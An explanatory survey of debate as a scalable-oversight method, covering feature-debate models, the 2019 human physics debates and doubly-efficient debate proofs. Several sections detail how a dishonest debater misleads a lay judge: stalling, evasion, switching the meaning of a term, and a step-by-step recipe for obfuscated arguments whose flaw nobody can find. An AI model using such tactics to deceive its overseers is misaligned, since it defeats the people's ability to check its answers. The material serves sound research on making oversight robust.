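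In one version of this idea, the judge publishes a random ranking of everything a debater might submit, and whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins. If each economist submits one case, the economist with 8 cases wins 20 per cent of the time. If they submit sets of four, the economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 different sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2 per cent of the time. The error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error rate falls much faster if the debaters can see each other's options.

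The politician must commit to the rule in advance and believe that the better side has more examples. If one good study outweighs thirty bad ones, counting examples gives the wrong answer. Good rules are also hard to find in general, because deciding whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete.

### A world made of features

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, applies this kind of model to AI debate. In its model, the world is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function f of the features, which is also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature and give their answers simultaneously. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

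The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, uses Bayes' rule to update them on each revealed feature, and ends with an expected value for f. A debater scores by giving an answer closer to that value than the opponent's answer is. Debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth when both debaters play optimally. The error is therefore large if the most persuasive answer is far from the truth, even if the discussion was informative.

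Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never gain by lying about features, because the judge can check one feature per debate and the opponent can say which. A single speaker has no opponent to direct the check. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) reports that in a later paper by Glazer and Rubinstein, about a listener who can verify only one aspect, the listener's best rule may have to be random.

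### The same contract with four statements and with two

Suppose a contract is safe if and only if clauses 3 and 14 are both sound. The judge starts by giving each clause an independent 50 per cent chance of being sound, and so gives the contract a 25 per cent chance of being safe. In fact both clauses are sound, so the right answer is 100 per cent.

If each debater has two statements, a debater who answered 1 can reveal both clauses. The judge then ends at 100 per cent whatever the opponent reveals, so both debaters should answer 1. More generally, debate finds the truth whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

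If each debater can make one statement, the debater who wants a high figure reveals clause 3, and the other reveals something irrelevant, such as the font. The judge ends at 50 per cent, so an answer of 0.5 now beats an answer of 1. Both debaters therefore answer 0.5, an error of 0.5, although they know that the contract is safe.

The judge would do worse with ten clauses and five statements per debater, ending with about a 3 per cent probability that a perfectly safe contract is safe. If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the claim is true only if each one is exactly 1, then a single unrevealed feature makes the judge assign the claim zero probability, because an exact 1 has zero probability in advance. If the claim is true, the error is then 1, the maximum.

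Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, since one side needs many statements and the other only has to avoid helping. But the judge is also partly to blame in the two-clause case, for treating what the debaters reveal as if they had not chosen it. Bob needed only one faulty clause, and he had a statement to spare. A judge who considered why Bob used it on the font would conclude that clause 14 is sound. The inference is weaker if Bob can miss things. If he would notice a fault in clause 14 only 80 per cent of the time, the judge should end up about 83 per cent confident that the clause is sound.

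### Confusing the judge and stalling

This inference is less helpful if no single feature favors either side. Suppose a rule has ten possible exceptions and each one that applies reverses the answer, so the answer depends on whether an odd number apply. If each exception has a 50% chance of applying, a judge who has heard about nine of them still can't tell which answer is more likely. Unless one debater has enough statements to reveal all ten, the judge's best answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in every world.

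If the exceptions are rare, the judge becomes confident but keeps changing sides, so whoever speaks last may win. For example, if each of the ten exceptions has a 1 per cent chance of applying and all ten do, the judge starts at 9 per cent for "odd", rises to 92 per cent on hearing of the first, and falls to 7 per cent on hearing of the second.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from this. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, because the error is at least half the gap between the judge's two final beliefs. A debate that passes the test may still be far from the truth. In the contract debate, when each debater makes one statement, the judge ends at 50 per cent in either order.

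A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose Bob correctly points out that clause 9 cancels the warranty, and the judge stops believing that the contract is safe. An annex restores the warranty, but Alice has to use a statement to say so. Before either of them spoke, the judge had ignored both the problem and its solution because they were so unlikely. If each such objection takes three statements to answer and Alice has only ten, she cannot answer four of them, and the judge will be left with a false impression even though Bob has said nothing false.

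### When the error stays small

Debate does better if each feature is a separate piece of evidence for or against one hypothesis, and the features are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, as survey answers from unconnected respondents roughly are. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the judge has already heard, so both debaters should present their strongest evidence. The order of speaking does not matter, and there is a single optimal answer.

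That answer can still be wrong if time is short. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice has one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds in her favor by 8, and Bob has three pieces that each multiply the odds in his favor by 4. If each side can present only one piece, the judge ends at 2 to 1 for Alice, or 67 per cent. If each can present up to two, the probability of her claim falls to 33 per cent, and with up to three it falls to the correct 11 per cent. In a short debate, equal time favors a side with one strong piece of evidence over a side with several weaker ones. The remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence each side has yet to present.

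Because both debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge knows that no later piece will be stronger than the latest one from the same side. If Bob's latest piece multiplied the odds by 1.2, each of his later pieces will multiply them by at most 1.2. The judge can stop once the losing side's remaining statements could no longer change the result. If the judge also knows that at most K features matter, the judge can use the strength of the last pieces to bound how far the verdict can be from the truth.

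In Kovařík and Carey's other favorable case, the first feature can change the answer by up to L/2, the second by up to L/4, the third by up to L/8, and so on. Each statement reveals one binary digit of one feature. An honest debater can reveal the important digits first, and the opponent can't undo this. Kovařík and Carey bound the error after N rounds by L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down, though an arithmetic slip in the proof makes this bound too strong for very short debates. After 100 rounds, the bound is less than a thousandth of L. Stalling fails here because no late revelation can change the answer much, whereas in the contract debate any one clause could overturn the answer.

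### Which debates these models describe

Kovařík and Carey don't settle which real debates have these favorable structures, but they suggest that choosing a car comes close to weighing independent evidence. The 2018 pixel game is very nearly a feature debate, as they intended. Debates in which the debaters quote from a text that the judge can't see are also very nearly feature debates. But the models assume that debaters choose their evidence perfectly. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in such debates to the debater with the correct answer, mainly because that debater chose poor quotations. Debate has less of an advantage over consultancy when the judge can see the text. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

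The models fit badly when the judge has all the evidence but can't follow it, as with a long proof or a program with a subtle bug. Revealing another line of the program doesn't help a judge who has already read them all. In the models, a feature also means the same thing to everyone, but debaters often agree on a fact and argue about what it implies. The models also require the judge to have correct probabilities for all the ways the world might be, and few judges do.

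The most important thing that feature debates leave out may be claims about more than a single feature. In a feature debate, Alice can't say that there are 15 primes below 50 and let Bob dispute it. Kovařík and Carey think such claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can attack, are critical to debate's success. They can add a lot in the example of the five weekday reports. In a variant that Glazer and Rubinstein consider, Alice names three days that she says channel A won, without quoting any report. Bob wins only if he can quote a report showing that she is wrong about one of them. The judge reads at most one report and never gives a wrong verdict.

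## The physics debates of 2019 and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice's claim that channel A won on three named days is easy to attack because it has only one meaning and Bob has seen every report. Real arguments often have neither advantage. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had people debate hard questions before judges who lacked the expertise to answer them. Whenever the debater with the wrong answer found a way to win, the team changed the rules. The rule changes stopped most of the tricks the team found, but not the last one.

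### Physics for judges who don't know physics

The human debaters stood in for AI systems. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and training an AI on a layperson's ratings creates the same problem. *Writeup* argues that rules that make experts honest before lay judges might also work on AI systems.

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that test concepts more than mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level fall, rise or stay the same when the cube melts? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team gave up on a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain the behavior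 seen in videos.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. Many workers rushed. The team then tried better judges who could talk to the debaters, but this didn't make up for the bad debate design. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

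The team's eventual target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They wanted more than a small improvement over an unaided judge because, in theory, the honest debater should have a systematic advantage. However, the published evidence is mostly individual debates and the participants' impressions of them. Barnes later told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work.

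### Evasion and other ways to steer a debate

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the weak parts of an argument. In one debate, the honest side asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question to regain control. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team responded by structuring the debates so that ignoring an objection no longer helps. Each debater supports an answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to the other side's claims. A debater who concedes an objection has to add it to their own argument. If the debater contests it, the objection can become the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

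A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework. This worked especially well if the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking the framework and never presented another. The team therefore had both sides write simultaneously and required each to make a positive case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reports that by December 2020 the team had also added a question to every round: given everything the two sides have said in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can make that question the next topic and explain why a set of true claims is misleading.

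Someone also has to choose the next topic. If the rules let a randomly selected debater choose, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same pointless question, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can assess. The judge can't choose well either, because two physicists who accuse each other of a mistake look much the same to a layperson. So the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points for a few rounds, expose it, and gain back more than they lost. A dishonest debater who gives up points to search an honest argument finds no mistake to expose.

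Claims about probabilities needed a separate scoring rule, because debaters who care only about how often they win will exaggerate. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent, the exaggerated figure will look slightly better than the honest one 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how strongly the outcome favors one side's figure over the other's. Measured in natural logarithms, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores better on average.

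### Two meanings of "the iceberg"

The new structure made another trick easier. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more, and that total stays the same.

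The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase in displacement, and the ice and the air together when the opponent disputed the step from displacement to spilling. Each reply was reasonable by itself, and a judge who focused on the last round could easily miss the change of meaning.

The judge can't rule against every debater who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are ambiguous too. Asking a debater to clarify helps little once they know which claim is under attack, because they can then pick the more convenient meaning.

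### Questioning a copy

The team's solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question, such as "Does the displacement include the air, or only the ice?" The copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't tell which answer would help. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge the most useful reply.

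If the copy says "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies contradict each other or refuse to answer, the opponent shows this to the judge. Under this rule, a statement means whatever its speaker would have said it meant right after making it.

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need, but there were far too many to list. A conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the idea of questioning copies of the debaters instead. This has much the same effect, because a debater still needs a consistent position from the start but only has to state the parts that someone asks about.

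Cross-examination also suits a judge who decides after the debate ends, because the questioning happens outside the main debate and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to questions beyond PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Nobody can copy a person, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, if a debater gives a surprising answer about an earlier statement, the debaters can go back to that statement, settle what it meant, and replay the debate from there. This requires some good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In the second, each debater has a partner who waits outside, then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question independently. The team had not yet tried the second version when they published *Writeup*.

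The team also had a theoretical worry about cross-examination. An honest debater needs to predict how the other side's copies will answer in order to attack the right claim. A dishonest debater therefore benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They thought this game had no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle on honest play.

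### A thousand steps and one mistake

Cross-examination shows what a debater meant, but this helps only if the opponent can then see the mistake. Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but the honest side could not say which step of the argument was mistaken.

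Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano also used a construction in formal logic to show how a debater can produce such an argument deliberately.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that both debaters consider 50 per cent likely and cannot check. She then makes two claims:

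1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Bob knows that one of them is wrong but can only guess which. Whichever he challenges, Alice supports it in the same way, with a new statement B that is also 50 per cent likely to be true. After ten such splits, the full argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, so Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it.

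To build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, a debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts it, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to prove almost anything, without needing to know which assumptions were false.

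### Why neither default is safe

Suppose a judge faces an argument with 1,000 steps. Alice says it is sound. Bob says at least one step is wrong, but he doesn't know which. The debaters narrow the dispute to one step, and the judge finds nothing wrong with that step.

The judge could accept any argument in which the opponent fails to show a flaw, which is roughly Christiano's rule for unchallenged claims. But this makes the debate unsound, because if one step is false and Bob has to guess which, Alice wins 999 times in 1,000 although her conclusion is wrong.

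If the judge instead rejects every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, Alice's false argument fails, but so does an honest argument of the same length. A dishonest Bob only has to say that one of the steps is wrong and that he can't tell which, and nobody can prove him wrong without checking every step. This rule preserves soundness but gives up completeness for every truth that needs a long argument. If both sides need long arguments, the judge can only call a draw. Barnes told Filan that they worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing draws as about one winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

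Checking a random sample of an argument's steps helps the judge surprisingly little. In the table, the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step, and the judge always recognizes a false step on reading it.

| Steps checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound, if the judge finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
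| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 90% | 91% |

To be about 90 per cent sure, the judge has to read 900 of the 1,000 steps, so the debate saves almost no work. A judge who can make mistakes does even worse. If the judge is 99.9 per cent sure of each step and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of their physics questions and found that a judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. They considered this probably unreasonable.

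The judge could decide more accurately if they knew whether Bob would have found a flaw if there was one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody could find in 2020. The honest debater gives the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest one argues that RSA-2048 must be prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Anyone who could reliably say which half of this argument was wrong could factor the number.

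The judge can tell the two arguments apart in this example. Mathematicians can check a short proof, so an opponent who claims it has a mistake should be able to point to it. Factoring is hard for everybody, so the judge can't conclude anything from a debater's failure to name a factor. Barnes and Christiano therefore didn't expect this example to cause real trouble. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that Bob could test Alice's claim to know about factors by asking a fresh copy of her about a product of numbers he had chosen himself, but that such tests aren't available for every problem.

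In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could find no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of many steps could undermine them. An experienced physicist might find the dishonest argument suspicious and could make that the topic of the debate. Barnes thought this was the obvious next thing to try, but doubted that it would work. The physicist's reason might be that an approach based on forces tends to get messy and one based on energy doesn't, and a layperson can't verify that without having worked through the same problems.

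### The premise that fails

The 2018 theorem is still true, but its proof relies on Bob having unlimited computing power whenever he has to pick the false half of Alice's claim. In the thousand-step argument, every split has a false half, so Bob always has a winning move, but he can't work out which move it is.

This can happen even if the judge checks the last step perfectly, the language is completely precise, and Alice is no cleverer than Bob. She doesn't know where the mistake is either. Irving and colleagues had bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here Alice can lie by making one convenient assumption per round, while Bob may have to search the entire argument to refute her.

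The debate takes more work when each step needs a long explanation. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. If Bob knows which step is wrong, Alice has to write out only 2,000 steps, and the judge reads one. If he doesn't know, they may have to go through all million. A cleverer set of rules can't avoid this alone. Li and colleagues proved that if the best argument for a claim is this fragile, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of steps.

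Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano said their only new observation was that people debating in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose and make it look like honest argument. They had hoped that a clever AI's way of representing a problem would guide it to the flaw in an enormous argument, but now considered this too optimistic.

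They describe the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for questions in MA, the class of questions for which a single AI can write out a complete proof that a fast randomized algorithm can check. MA is the randomized version of NP, the class that the 2018 paper said one AI could achieve without an opponent. In practice, if a developer has the resources to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their full arguments and let a model trained to imitate the judge read them.

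### What Barnes and Christiano concluded

Barnes and Christiano still thought that debate might verify arguments too large for a person to check unaided. But they concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps and fail only if at least 200 of them are false. If it does fail, checking 20 random steps will catch a false one about 99 per cent of the time.

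They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer because of years of experience, but unable to write down in a reasonable time an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI that has learned good instincts from its training data would be in the same position. Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

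Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. The first was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) later took roughly this approach. The second was to find a reason to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue each case. Christiano was working on this second idea, in which people judge whether the general rules behind a model's predictions are plausible. Barnes and Christiano expected to learn more about these questions from theory and machine learning experiments than from further debates between people.

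The practical evidence for obfuscated arguments is weaker than the theoretical case. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of them and "eyeballed" them, and that others shouldn't necessarily regard the problem as established. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes considered it plausible that the recipe for constructing such arguments doesn't work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in 2019 could have won with better tactics, such as relying on several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. If Irving is right, the good results some of those experiments report are only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

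## How few rulings a judge needs to make

In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, Bob knows that Alice's argument has a false step but lacks the computing power to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting debate to problems where Bob can redo all of Alice's work and compare the results. They prove that the judge then needs human rulings on very little of the work, sometimes on a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and three others, 2026) shows that the judge also needs to read very few bits of a debate, but this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

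### One ruling on a long contract

Doubly-efficient debate starts from a procedure M that would solve the problem in T steps. M can be a program or a set of instructions in English, and some of its steps query the human-judgement oracle. T may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. The honest debater should need little more computing time than it takes to run M. The judge should need much less, and the number of human rulings should ideally stay the same however long M runs. The dishonest debater must do worse even with unlimited computing power.

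Suppose M checks a contract of 1,000 clauses by testing every pair of clauses for a contradiction. A person who followed M would have to judge 499,500 pairs. Alice claims that the contract contains no contradiction. The debate has three stages.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step of M, including the answer she expects a person to give about each pair.
2. Bob runs M himself, finds the first entry where his record differs from hers, and names it.
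3. The judge reads that entry and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks whether it follows from them. If the entry answers a question about two clauses, the judge puts the question to a person.

If Alice's record is correct, it passes the check whichever entry Bob names. If the contract contains a contradiction, Alice's record must contain a mistake. The first entry that differs from Bob's record is a mistake, because the two records agree on everything before it. So the honest debater always wins, and the debate uses at most one human ruling.

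Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination, because the judge looks up only the entries that matter. They also give a version without cross-examination, which uses the halving from the 2018 proof. Bob can find the false half by running both halves, which takes him fewer than 2T steps over the whole debate. In the 2018 proof, T could be exponentially large, so no real debater could have run that many steps.

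Irving and colleagues had to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is now a theorem for the problems that doubly-efficient debate covers, at least in the sense that a computationally feasible honest strategy beats every dishonest one. The theorem relies on Bob knowing what a person would say about any of the 499,500 pairs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate running after training as well, but without people. The user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw.

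### When people disagree

Two lawyers may disagree about whether clause 14 contradicts clause 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model such disagreement by treating each question to the oracle as if it were put to a randomly chosen person. The oracle then answers yes to a given question with a fixed probability, independently of its earlier answers.

M is now a random process, which brings back the 2018 paper's unsolved problem of a dishonest Alice who picks convenient chance outcomes. The new protocol prevents this by making both debaters contribute to every chance outcome. Each step of M goes like this:

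1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. (Separate copies of the debaters do this, so neither can adapt its number.) The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, she records yes, and otherwise no.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people the question and rules against Alice if the share who say yes is too far from her figure.

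Suppose Alice gives yes a probability of 0.75, and the two debaters pick the random numbers 0.62 and 0.91. These add up to 1.53. Alice drops the whole number to get 0.53, and records yes because 0.53 is below 0.75. The result is random as long as one debater picks a number at random, whatever the other does. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit Alice records is the verdict.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people about that one study. Alice wins if roughly three quarters call it flawed, because she only has to describe human opinion accurately, not show that the study is flawed.

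If Bob stops the debate at a step where Alice's figure is accurate enough, he loses at least 98 per cent of the time, so he has little reason to make frivolous objections. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is honest, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. These guarantees are weak mainly because M itself may give the right answer only two times in three. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the guaranteed chance of a correct verdict from 60 to 99 per cent.

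### Small errors that add up

Alice can still cheat by misstating every probability slightly. Suppose M asks one person about each of a contract's 1,000 clauses and rejects the contract if anyone objects. Nobody would object to any clause, but Alice wants the contract rejected, so she claims that each clause has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing an objection. The debate then has a 63 per cent chance of recording at least one objection. Bob can dispute any clause, but the judge would have to ask roughly 3,000 people about it to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an objection if Alice's figure were right. That is three times the 1,000 answers needed to ask one person about every clause.

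The theorem therefore needs a stability condition on M. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to the same question. In other words, if every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the chance that M outputs 1 changes by less than K points.

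Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the average of a population's yes-or-no answers with whether the number of yeses is odd. If each person's probability of saying yes is slightly wrong, the average barely changes, but the chance of an odd number can change greatly. With 100 people whose answers are certain, an error of one percentage point in each person's probability changes that chance by 43 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking whether the number is odd is almost meaningless, since one wrong answer reverses the result.

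The table lists the resources that the three protocols need, ignoring constant factors. S is the amount of memory that M uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, consistent answers | T log T | S log T | fixed number |
| Full record, consistent answers | T log T | l log T | fixed number |
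| Noisy answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

K can be as large as T, and the noisy protocol saves human work only if K is much smaller than √T. The constant factors also matter a great deal in practice. In the published proof, the judge takes 192d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K. For K = 1 that is nearly 20 million answers. Following M directly takes at most one answer per step, so debate would save human effort only if M had more than about 20 million steps. A more careful proof could presumably reduce this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and that version has different constants. (They say they did this mainly to learn Lean.)

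The proof also requires the debaters to predict human opinion very accurately. For K = 1, the judge rules against Alice if her figure differs from the poll by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If Alice said 75 per cent when the true figure was 74 and Bob objected, she would almost certainly lose. No real system is likely to be this accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate knowledge of human opinion would be enough.

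### Which problems fall outside

Alice can propose a plan with a written justification, so the user doesn't have to supply M. The debate then covers both the justification and how the plan is carried out. In the caffeine example, the researcher would only ask the question, and M would be instructions to check every step of Alice's justification and then follow her plan. The guarantee covers any answer whose justification people could check in full with a polynomial amount of work. That amount doesn't include the work of finding the plan.

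Other answers have no justification of this kind, for example when an AI relies on instincts it learned from its training data. Its developers could treat the AI's own arithmetic as the procedure M, but the debate would then show only that the AI had done the arithmetic correctly, not whether its answer was true. Debate also can't settle how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ if the only method is to test each number, because neither debater could run that many tests.

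The noisy theorem isn't useful for fragile procedures, but they can sometimes be repaired. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If M did this with five people per clause in the contract above, Alice's shading would produce a false objection in about 1 in 100,000 debates instead of 63 in 100. Taking the majority answer doesn't help with questions that divide people almost evenly. It also doesn't help if most people make the same mistake, since their answer would count as correct in the model.

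Chen and colleagues also question whether the second AI is necessary, objecting that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal ability, because its honest debater can beat a far more powerful opponent as long as it can run M. The objection about truthfulness is fairer, because somebody still has to train a debater to use the honest strategy.

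In their alternative, a single AI proves its answer by responding to the judge's challenges. This works if the result of M stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The judge can then check a random sample. In one of their protocols, the number of human rulings is roughly proportional to 1/ε, but that protocol is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. The contract with 499,500 pairs doesn't qualify, because one contradiction changes the result. Chen and colleagues explain, citing Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that a judge facing a single AI would have to check every answer in such a case. In a debate, Bob tells the judge which pair to look at. An opponent is therefore most useful when the result depends on a few answers that Bob can find.

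### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures only how much the judge reads and leaves out human judgement. The judge has to work out f(x), where x is a string of n bits and f is a known function whose value is 0 or 1. Both debaters see all of x. One argues that f(x) = 1 and the other that f(x) = 0, and they write messages of any length. The judge then reads bits one at a time, from either x or the transcript, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the fewest bits a judge can read in the worst case and still always side with an honest debater who plays well.

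The main upper bound concerns circuits. A circuit computes f with a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. If f has a circuit of size m, then

DQC(f) ≤ log m + 3,

where the logarithm is to base 2 and m is a power of 2. The proof is a debate in which Alice claims that f(x) = 1.

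1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose value he says is wrong. This takes log m bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's message, Alice's value for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. If an input comes from x, the judge reads it there and doesn't rely on Alice.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't match the inputs, or if he has named the last gate and she gave its value as 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

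If f(x) = 1, Alice can write the true values, and every gate passes. If f(x) = 0, every gate can match its inputs only if all the values are true, including the 0 at the last gate. So Alice has either written that 0, which Bob can point to, or made a mistake at some gate.

The circuit in the table below computes whether at least two of three bits are 1. The input x is 1, 0, 0, so the true answer is 0, but Alice claims it is 1.

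| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value | Matches its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | x₃ and gate 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | gate 1 or gate 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Alice's value for gate 4 is false, but it follows from her value for gate 3, so Bob has to name gate 3. The judge reads two bits from Bob and three more for the check. Reading x itself would have taken only three bits, so this debate didn't save the judge any reading.

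The debate saves the judge work when the circuit is large. In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads 23 bits in total. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

Another debate lets the judge read fewer bits for some shallow circuits, in which no path from x to the output passes through many gates. If AND and OR gates alternate, the debaters can start at the last gate and take turns choosing an input until they reach a bit of x. The judge reads their choices and that bit, a total of one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a balanced tree of 1,023 gates and depth 10, this is 11 bits, compared with 13 for the other method. For a million gates at depth 1,000, it would be 1,001 bits.

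### Letting the debaters do the judge's work

Many functions are too hard for small circuits but still have a debate that an ordinary program can judge. The cross-examination lemma shows that if f has a debate whose judge could be a circuit of size m, then DQC(f) ≤ log m + 3, even if computing f directly would take a much larger circuit. The debaters first hold the original debate. Alice then writes down every step of the original judge's computation, Bob names a step, and a new judge checks it.

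The lemma leads to the paper's main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomial amount of advice. The advice is an extra string that may depend on the length of x but not on x itself.

Irving and colleagues showed that every question in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and the same holds with advice. If that judge is a circuit of size nᶜ, the lemma gives a judge who reads about c log n + 3 bits. Conversely, a judge who reads at most a log n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ different places across all possible answers. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists what the judge should read next and how to rule.

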